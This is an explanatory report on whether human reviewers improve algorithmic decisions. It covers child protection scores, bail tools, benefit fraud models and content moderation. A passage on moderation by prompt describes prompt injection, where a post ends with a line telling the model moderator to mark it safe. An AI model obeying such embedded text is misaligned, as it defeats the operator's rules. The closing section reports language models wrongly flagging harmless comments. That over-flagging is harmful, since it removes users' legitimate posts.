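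The researchers measured the results with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Earlier drafts of the paper reported a 29 percent reduction. If the tool made no difference, a gap of at least 21 percent would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, narrowly missing the usual standard of 5 in 100. The result for an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment does meet that standard, but the researchers' plan for the trial had not specified how to combine them.

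Staff investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had the tool, and those with the tool did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But they made better choices about which children to investigate. The children they did not investigate later came to less harm than those whom staff without the tool did not investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when staff had the tool, compared with 6 percent when staff did not.

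Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped staff who did not follow it because it saved them from piecing together a long family history and let them concentrate on the new report. Teams with access to a score mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time slightly more often in their notes. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. A high score was not a sufficient reason to visit a family, since 30 percent of the children with the top score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and state law does not treat every allegation as abuse or neglect.

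The paper also concludes that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This is an estimate, because the law would not have allowed a trial in which software made the decisions. The researchers imagined a program that always investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and applied it to the group whose staff had no tool. Where the program would have made the same decision as staff, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. If only staff had investigated, they assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the program. If only the program would have investigated, they tried a range of guesses about how much an investigation would have helped.

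Under the realistic guesses, staff with the tool did slightly better than the program, but the difference could be due to chance. Since the assumptions favoured the program, even a tie reflects well on the staff. This evidence is weaker than the finding about injuries, which comes from comparing two groups of real children.

According to a related calculation, requiring staff to investigate every child with the top score of 20 would probably have prevented some harm before the tool arrived, but little afterwards. Without the tool, children with that score whom staff did not investigate came to much more harm than the average child, while with the tool, such children came to only slightly more harm than average.

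### What happened in other counties

A trial in Northampton County also found benefits. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors decided who needed closer scrutiny. Access to the risk score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors seem to have acted on high scores.

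The two trials also measured success differently. A later report is made only if somebody notices a problem and calls, and a child in foster care no longer lives with the people callers had reported. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in later reports even though injuries fell, and they consider reports a noisy measure of harm.

The effects were smaller in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let staff see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two kinds of meeting, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When staff could see a score, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk cases and more often chose a less intrusive form of investigation. Their handling of higher-risk cases changed little,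 and the effects faded over time. A trial that ends after a year or so may therefore overstate a tool's long-term effects.

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, help explain why a score may change so little. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some teams could look up a score, but only after they had discussed the case and formed a view. High scores changed just two decisions. In one, caseworkers had meant to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 made them reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted them to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family.

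Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and explained away those that did not. They found mid-range scores of little use, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. They pointed out that the score could not reflect a recent divorce or a fresh injury, because the software did not read the new report. They also knew which callers to trust and whether a family was already getting help. But they had little training in how the tool worked, and some of their explanations were wrong. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. The study examined the discussions and did not follow the children afterwards, so we can't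 tell how often the caseworkers were right to stand by their decisions.

The timing of the score may matter. In Douglas County, people saw it after they had made up their minds, whereas the teams in the Colorado trial saw it before they began to deliberate. Neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

### Judges and bail

Courts have used similar scores for longer. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release someone on a signature alone or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in which researchers randomly selected the hearings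 where the judge would see the recommendation.

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5 percent of the cases in which he or she saw it. Little of this agreement seems to be deference, because the judge also made the decision the tool would have recommended in 70 percent of the cases in which he or she did not see the recommendation. Seeing it therefore changed only about one decision in 18. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge overrode it almost half the time.

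To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the records. If a judge releases somebody who then misses court, the mistake is visible. If a judge demands bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it, nobody ever finds out. Randomisation gets round this. Suppose that in one group of cases

- *p* is the share of people who would misbehave if the judge released them on a signature,
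- *r* is the share whom the judge releases on a signature and who do misbehave, and
- *c* is the share from whom the judge demands cash bail.

Of the people who would misbehave, the judge has released *r*, so the other *p* − *r* must be among those facing cash bail. Everyone else facing cash bail, a share of *c* − (*p* − *r*), is a false positive. Adding the false negatives, *r*, gives:

share of wrong decisions = 2*r* + *c* − *p*

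Nobody knows *p*, but random selection makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. The court's records give *r* and *c*, so we can tell whether the judge made more or fewer mistakes with the tool, even though we don't know the total number of mistakes.

The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. They also estimated how the tool would have done without a judge. No defendants had their bail set by the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range, but it was narrow enough to show that the tool would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need the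 incentive.

By this measure, the judge was right to override the tool so often. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, and other research suggests that judges vary widely. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Some of these judges did better than the algorithm. To see what distinguished the judges who did well, the researchers then collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used.

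Both the better and the worse judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used it well. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how someone will behave.

Judges also compare poorly with a stronger algorithm. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. They found that judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the risk range, not just the riskiest. Judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor and too harsh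 with low-risk people whose charge was serious. In a simulation, following the model could have reduced crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The researchers had to estimate how people whom judges had jailed would have behaved, and no court tried the model. Still, human review may worsen the decisions of a good tool even if it improves those of a crude one.

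### Do people trust the machine too much?

Laboratory and workplace studies have found automation bias in several fields. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because software wrongly suggests a disease. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, a known danger for pilots in highly automated cockpits. De-Arteaga and colleagues report in their review of this research that people rely on software more when the task is complex or time is short, and less when they must answer to others for the result.

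The same review describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. People who have seen software make a mistake may stop using it even when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than they are. Most of this evidence comes from forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades, whereas research on automation bias has concentrated on diagnosis and fault-finding, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. Nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will return to court, so a judge may feel more justified in disagreeing with a forecast than a pilot would in disagreeing with an instrument.

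This may be why child protection staff and judges seem to ignore software's recommendations more readily than they follow them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. There is little reason to expect the same of clerks who check fraud flags all day, since Michigan's fraud investigators and the British officials who suspended Child Benefit both let thousands of wrong flags through.

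But those officials may not have shown automation bias. Automation bias means disregarding evidence that contradicts the machine, and they often had no such evidence. Warning them not to trust the computer would do little good unless they also had something to check it against, such as a payslip.

We can't judge reviewers by how often they override recommendations unless we also have evidence of what happened afterwards. The Dane County judge and the weaker judges in the study of 62 all departed from the recommendations, some for good reasons and some for bad ones.

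### Adding a tool or adding a person

Most of these studies gave a tool to people who were already making the decisions. On platforms and in many benefit schemes, the software is already in place, and the proposal is to add a human reviewer. A trial showing that a score helps people decide does not show that a reviewer improves the software's decisions. Testing that requires comparing the software with and without a reviewer.

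| Setting | People with the tool, compared with people alone | People with the tool, compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection in Colorado | Fewer injuries | Slightly better by estimate, but possibly chance |
| Bail in Dane County | No clear change | Fewer mistakes, by estimate |
| Predicting reoffending (experiment) | More accurate | Less accurate |

The last row shows an experiment by Green and Chen, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Participants who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than those who did not (middle column), but they would have done better still by copying the algorithm (right-hand column). The second comparison, which is discouraging, matters more for an agency deciding whether to put a person in charge of the software's output.

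The result in Dane County was the opposite. The tool did not help the judge, but if the county had been setting bail by formula, having that judge review the results would have reduced its mistakes.

In the two field studies, none of the right-hand results comes from a group whose cases the software decided. Agencies cannot easily test software by letting it decide cases alone when children's safety or people's liberty is at stake. A platform could do this more easily, by letting software alone decide a random sample of minor cases and having people review another. The Allegheny fault shows what staff do with output that is known to be wrong, but not how often they also overrode scores that were right.

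### When people add accuracy

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether reviewers had information the software lacked. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado knew what the caller had said, which was not among the software's inputs. In experiments on predicting reoffending, participants often receive the same few facts as the algorithm, so they can improve on its predictions only by weighing those facts better, which is the task software does best.

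It also helps if people know what the software has left out. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and software are more likely to improve on each other when the people are better at the task and know what they do better. The Colorado staff knew that the score summarised a family's history and ignored the new allegation, so they could treat it as only part of the evidence. In Douglas County, where some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training material, staff had to guess the reason for a surprising score. The designers of the Colorado tool kept its inputs narrow, partly to remind staff that their own work still mattered.

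Time probably matters too. Caseworkers in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, which would take an hour of staff time for a team of five, as in the Colorado trial. The benefits in Colorado came mostly from cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. This does not prove that longer discussions improve decisions, because teams spend longer on difficult cases, where a summary of the family's history may help most. But a moderator with ten seconds for each post cannot review it the way these teams reviewed their cases.

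The evidence for group discussion is weaker. Every team in the Colorado trial made its decisions together, so the researchers could not compare groups with individuals. Larger teams may have gained more from the tool, but the difference could be due to chance, and the county did not assign people to teams at random. The Dane County judge, who did better than the tool, decided alone. Someone in a group may at least voice a doubt, as happened in both Douglas County cases in which a score changed the outcome.

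People also need to find out when they were wrong. In one well-known experiment, ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool called COMPAS. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the participants learned immediately after each prediction whether it was correct, and that people did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

Real reviewers rarely get feedback on their decisions, and the feedback they do get is lopsided. A judge may well hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but can't find out that someone they jailed would have come back to court. A child protection worker who closes a case learns of a mistake only if somebody reports the family again or the child is badly hurt. An official who refuses benefit claims learns of mistakes mainly through appeals, and so may never find out about the eligible people who gave up.

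## Who bears the errors, and does human review even them out?

In 2024–25, the fraud model for Universal Credit advances was 2.27 times as likely to flag a foreign national as a UK national. DWP found that employees refused about the same share of flagged requests from both groups, so honest foreign claimants could therefore expect to get their money eventually. But foreign claimants were still more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be flagged and then cleared, and so to have their money delayed by a false alarm.

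Reviewers in this position can keep unequal flagging from leading to unequal refusals, although they can't undo the delay. They can also make the inequality worse if they trust the software more readily when it flags people they already distrust.

### Where unequal errors come from

A classifier learns from cases that people have already judged, so it can learn their prejudices. Suppose a benefit office has investigated migrants more often than other claimants for years, and has found more fraud among them partly for that reason. A model trained on its files will keep sending investigators to migrants. The model may also appear accurate, because the office will test it on cases from the same files.

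Removing nationality from the data doesn't necessarily help, because other facts, such as a migrant's short employment record or new bank account, can act as proxies for it. In August 2026 the IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, closed its inquiry into the advances model. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP satisfied the watchdog that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This rules out the most direct kind of discrimination but doesn't explain why the model flagged foreign nationals so often. If nationality was not an input in 2024–25 either, the disparity must have come from other facts about their claims.

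Some groups also appear too rarely in the training data, or in too few forms. Hartmann and colleagues describe a research dataset in which 70 percent of the sexist tweets and 90 percent of the racist ones came from a single author. A classifier trained on these tweets might recognise one person's style and miss racism from anyone else.

### When base rates differ

Even with good data and no prejudice, a filter will usually make unequal errors if one group breaks the rule more often than another. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the share of innocent people whom a filter flags:

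FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here

- *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who break the rule,
- PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, the share of flagged members who did break it,
- FNR (false negative rate) is the share of rule-breakers whom the filter misses, and
- FPR (false positive rate) is the share of innocent members whom the filter flags.

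Suppose a filter for benefit fraud screens two groups of 1,000 people, and fraud is twice as common in the second group. In each group, the filter has a precision of 50 percent and misses 30 percent of fraudsters.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fraudsters flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Innocent people | 900 | 800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 70 | 140 |
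| Share of innocent people flagged | 7.8% | 17.5% |

The filter is equally precise in both groups and catches the same share of fraudsters, yet it flags innocent members of the second group more than twice as often. To bring that group's false positive rate down to 7.8 percent, the agency could flag only 62 of its innocent members. If the agency still caught 140 fraudsters, precision in that group would rise to 69 percent, and the agency would be flagging members of the first group on weaker evidence than members of the second. If it kept precision at 50 percent, it would catch only 62 of the 200 fraudsters. When base rates differ, no useful filter that sometimes flags innocent people can have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate in both groups.

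An investigator may care most about precision because she needs to know how seriously to take a flag, but an innocent claimant has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged. The claimant's concern seems more important if a flag can stop someone's income before anyone has checked whether the flag is right, as happened with Child Benefit.

The same formula applies to decisions people make, with or without software. Suppose reviewers clear 80 percent of the innocent people flagged in each group and let no fraudsters through. The share of innocent people refused then falls to 1.6 percent in the first group and 3.5 percent in the second. The second group's rate is still more than twice the first group's, but the gap has shrunk from almost 10 percentage points to about 2. Accurate reviewers can therefore help the worse-off group a great deal without treating its members differently.

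Agencies should be slow to blame a disparity on base rates, however. They know only about the violations they have detected, and an office that investigates one group more heavily will detect more violations in that group.

### Dialect and identity in speech filters

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found biased labels in collections of tweets used to train hate speech classifiers. People had more often labelled a tweet as abusive if it had features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers drew labellers' attention to the dialect, the labellers rated fewer of the tweets as offensive. Some of the bias therefore seems to have come from unfamiliarity with the dialect, which a reviewer who knows it could correct.

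Hartmann and colleagues found similar problems in the five commercial services they tested. The services over-flagged posts related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also wrongly flagged slurs that group members had reclaimed and replies that challenged hate speech, and they missed hateful posts that used coded language, especially about LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

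Wrongful removals and missed abuse can affect the same people. A filter may remove a gay user's post objecting to abuse but leave the abuse up because it contains no slur. Twitch's AutoMod can also miss abuse that contains no slurs. Human review before removal could save the user's post, but a moderator is unlikely to see the abuse unless somebody reports it.

Results like these depend on what researchers test. An earlier audit of Perspective, one of two Google services among the five, found that it sometimes over-flagged posts about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them. That audit did not cover dialects or coded hate speech.

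### Benefit systems in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch tax authority used a classifier to pick out risky applications for childcare benefit, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality, and demanded that some repay tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*).

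These officials could seek facts that the software lacked, an ability that had helped reviewers elsewhere. But the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The classifier pointed officials towards families of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin, and the investigations that should have cleared innocent families added to the discrimination.

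Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, which had examined Rotterdam's model, followed the attempt with other news organisations. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers gave some training cases more weight. In tests, this largely removed the difference. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, which suggests that a correction that works on past cases may not last with new applicants. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

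In Britain, the advances model had a worse disparity on another characteristic than on nationality. DWP compared groups on how often the model flagged them and how often employees then refused the flagged requests. A ratio of 1 means a group did not differ from its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged by the model | Refused after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
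| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for the youngest claimants could reflect a higher base rate of fraud, since employees also refused more of their flagged requests. A higher base rate can't explain the figures for people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them almost three times as often as the comparison group, but those flags were much less likely to lead to a refusal. Employees corrected many of these false alarms, but the claimants still had to wait.

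DWP has taken sensible precautions against bias among the employees. They do not see a risk score and do not know that the model selected a request. DWP also mixes high-risk requests with others from a control group, so employees can't assume that every request they review is suspicious. But DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag, with no independent check. If employees were harsher on foreign claimants, equal refusal rates could hide unequal treatment.

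Evidence about disabled claimants is mixed. An internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In the later figures, the model flagged people who had reported an illness only about a third as often as others. However, illness is not the same as disability, and DWP did not have enough data to test for disability in the legal sense.

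In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. The answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to an employee for a check before payment. But the MP could not tell from the answer who bears the errors.

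DWP has also disclosed that it is testing another model, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every decision and that DWP is keeping some of the model's criteria confidential. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 percent of these reviews identify a payment error. Choosing claims better could spare many people an unnecessary review. But it could also concentrate the remaining unnecessary reviews on a few groups, so DWP would need to publish results by group as well as total savings.

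### Do reviewers resist discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of how well they would do a job. They also received some money and decided how much to return, as a test of how they would treat a lender.

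The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict these results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" kind used neither. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one kind of model. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

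The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model's advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic model changed the preference for women to one for men and pushed choices towards Germans. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with or without a model.

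EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They probably reduced the generic model's discrimination but did not remove it.

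Participants also had a financial reason to follow the advice. They earned more for choosing applicants who performed well, but not for choosing fairly, and most would have earned more by following either model every time. In later interviews, the 13 participants interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A warning about discrimination may have little effect on a bank employee whose manager rewards only profitable loans.

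### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes. It can make a biased system worse even if reviewers often override the software. Suppose a caseworker overrides half of all fraud flags, but nearly all the people she clears have Dutch surnames. Her high override rate would look like independent judgement, but the remaining flags would fall mainly on migrants.

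Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this in experiments in which participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and decided which of three teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a predicted performance score that participants believed came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe.

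Most participants ignored the score. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, about 12 percent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the second, the researchers gave that teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100.

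This is weaker evidence about algorithms than it appears. Among participants who thought the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The gap was larger for scores from consultants, at 12.9 and 6.2 percent, though the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. People may tend to accept any advice that fits a stereotype, so replacing consultants with software would not necessarily make the problem worse.

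The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found the opposite pattern. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0 percent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent when she had the Dutch one. The experiment took place in February 2021, just after the childcare benefit scandal brought down the government, and a third of all participants mentioned the scandal when asked about public bodies' use of algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered as they thought they should, which is easier in a survey than in an office with real cases.

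Evidence from courts suggests that selective adherence also happens in practice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Stevenson of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required judges to consider risk scores before deciding whether to release defendants. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The study used court records, so the judges may have been responding to other differences between the cases. But Green and Chen found a similar pattern in experiments, where participants gave more weight to high scores for Black defendants and to low scores for white ones.

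### When staff narrowed the gap

Child protection staff in Allegheny County reduced racial bias by overriding the county's biased screening tool, according to a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Cheng and colleagues calculated that if staff had simply followed the tool, the share of Black children they investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The actual gap was 9 points.

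A smaller gap in investigations may not mean a smaller gap in errors. If more Black children in these reports were in danger, equal rates of investigation would leave more of them without help. If callers reported Black families on weaker grounds, even a 9-point gap would be too large. The county can't tell from its own records whether either is true, because it rarely learns what happened to children nobody visited.

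Staff are not always fairer than the tool. In Allegheny, staff corrected the tool, but in the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving staff access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that the score may have led staff to judge low-risk Black children by the same standard as other low-risk children.

These results differ from the Commission's partly because the reviewers had different information. Allegheny's staff knew what the caller had said and could read the family's records. In interviews, they said they judged the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. The Commission's participants saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used. They could reject its advice, but they had no interview notes or references to check whether it had underrated a particular woman.

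But the Dutch tax officials could also get more information, and they did not use it to protect innocent families. The nature of the work may explain why. A child protection worker can do serious harm by ignoring a family or by investigating it needlessly, so she has reason to doubt both high and low scores. A fraud investigator who expects to find fraud can treat a missing document as further proof. Asking for more papers then gives the investigator more chances to find fault, especially if the family struggles with the language of the forms.

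Experiments are better at isolating the effect of advice, since researchers can change a name or a model and keep everything else the same. They are worse at reproducing a job in which people know the software, answer to a supervisor and discuss cases with colleagues. Allegheny is the closer comparison for an agency whose reviewers will have time and access to case files. If reviewers will see a short summary and a recommended answer, the Commission's experiment is probably the better guide.

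### Whose standards do moderators apply?

Benefit rules define who is eligible, even if the facts are hard to establish, but moderators often disagree about what a moderation rule should cover. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the opinions of 16,221 Americans who had each judged some of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women wanted removal 33 percent of the time and men 30 percent. Asian participants wanted it 39 percent of the time and Black participants 35 percent, both more often than white participants.

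These differences are small, but they can add up when one group supplies most of the moderators. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, a randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of male moderators rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent.

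Choosing moderators who reflect the population would not necessarily make protection equal. Black users received the least protection under every realistic mix of moderators that Chen and Lee tried, including one that matched the American population. Gay, lesbian and bisexual users caught up with others only when they made up about 40 percent of the moderators, or about 70 percent when each decision took a majority vote of five moderators. Voting by several moderators can make decisions more consistent, but it can also let the others outvote members of the group that a comment is aimed at.

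The simulation has two important limits. Its participants gave their own opinions, whereas professional moderators are supposed to apply a platform's written rules, which may narrow the differences. It also counted only the toxicity that moderators removed, not the harmless comments removed with it, so a team that deleted everything would be scored as protecting everyone perfectly.

Platforms also use judgements like these to train their classifiers. If the labellers and reviewers come from similar groups, reviewers may approve the software's mistakes because they would have made the same ones. Additional reviewers from those groups would mostly agree with the existing reviewers.

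Moderators can also favour whoever sounds more official. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Participants showed no clear preference for either side in the original disputes. When the researchers edited the statements, for example by adding a threat, technical language or an offer of compensation, participants shifted towards favouring the business. Several of these changes helped the business even when they appeared in the customer's statement. Participants tended to see a business's offer of compensation as sincere, but a customer's request for a discount as opportunistic.

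Half of the participants also received advice that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had written it using experienced moderators' judgements. The advice reduced most of the biases towards businesses. However, participants who received it were newly swayed by citations of outside authorities, and one said a citation seemed more trustworthy because AI had checked it. Advice pointing out flaws in one side's argument moved participants towards the customer, while advice giving reasons to support a side had no clear effect.

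## Can language models supply the contextual judgement?

A human reviewer may improve on a filter by reading the text better, finding facts missing from the record, or being accountable for the decision. Language models can now do much of the reading and help collect facts. They can't be held accountable for a decision, although the US government tried to blame ChatGPT in court after officials used it to help cancel more than 1,400 humanities grants.

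### How moderation by prompt works

In moderation by prompt, an operator writes its rules in ordinary language and gives them to a language model with a post. The model returns a verdict and, usually, a reason. Suppose a school's rule is "Remove racial abuse, but leave posts that report or condemn it", and a student posts a screenshot of insults with the caption "He sent me this last night". The model might return the verdict "leave" and the reason "the user is reporting abuse".

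Keyword filters and older classifiers may flag such a post for the insults alone. The language model can do better because it has learned from a wide range of text how people use words, and because it reads the rule, including the exception, alongside the caption.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this approach "policy-as-prompt". It appeals partly because an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, whereas an older classifier needs retraining. Some models are built for this work. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of unsafe categories and labels each post safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy and explains its decision.

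The operator has less control than this suggests. The model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over the operator's. A post may also contain instructions, such as a last line telling the moderator to mark it as safe, and the model may follow them. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it does not affect keyword lists. The model also receives only the context that the operator sends. If the school's system sends the screenshot without the caption, the model has to classify the post without the text that explains why the student posted it.

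### Do models read context as people do?

The best evidence that language models can supply this judgement comes from Davidson (2026), *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations aligned with human judgement*, published in Nature Human Behaviour. Davidson gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts. The posts varied in several ways at once, including the slurs used and the user's demographics, which makes it possible to measure how much each detail affects a decision. The models included GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and some open-weight models, which anyone can download. Davidson compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people and found that the larger, more advanced models took context into account much as the people did.

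The preprint *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o recognised the norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. The five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested often got this wrong.

However, to apply those norms, a model has to infer who is speaking. If an account has no photo or real name, the model may have to guess from the user's dialect or interests. The same ability could lead it to treat two users differently when their identity should not matter. Davidson found that biases related to demographics and wording were still pervasive.

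Agreement with people is also an imperfect test. Women and men, for example, want slightly different comments removed, so a model that matches the average person may still serve some users badly. Real posts also often depend on a long thread or a local joke, which a simulated post can leave out.

### Harmless comments that models flag

Language models can also mistake harmless comments for toxic ones. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 30,000 news-website comments that human labellers had not considered toxic. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5, and six smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

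Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless comments that contained an offensive term than of those that did not. But when GPT-4o was tested on this collection and two others, about half of its false positives contained no such term. Comments without an offensive term were wrongly flagged at a lower rate, but they were far more common, making up 28,619 of the 30,000 news comments. A list of exceptions for harmless uses of offensive terms would therefore leave many false positives in place.

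GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, flagged the comment "Yes you are." The comment could be encouragement or an insult, depending on what came before it, and a human moderator who saw only those three words would also have to guess.

To find out what the models were assuming, Wang and colleagues took short comments without offensive terms and asked each model who had probably written them, and in what situation. They then used software that measures similarity in meaning to compare both the comment and the imagined scenario with a list of topics. For each topic, they calculated:

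amplification = share of scenarios closer to the topic than the comment was − share further from it

They did this for comments the model had wrongly flagged and for comments it had correctly passed, then subtracted the second result from the first. A positive difference means the model associates the topic more strongly with harmless comments it wrongly flags than with those it correctly passes. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B all showed this pattern strongly for debate, conspiracy and politics. In another experiment, adding a topic cue before a comment changed how often models flagged it, so the topic seems to affect the verdict itself.

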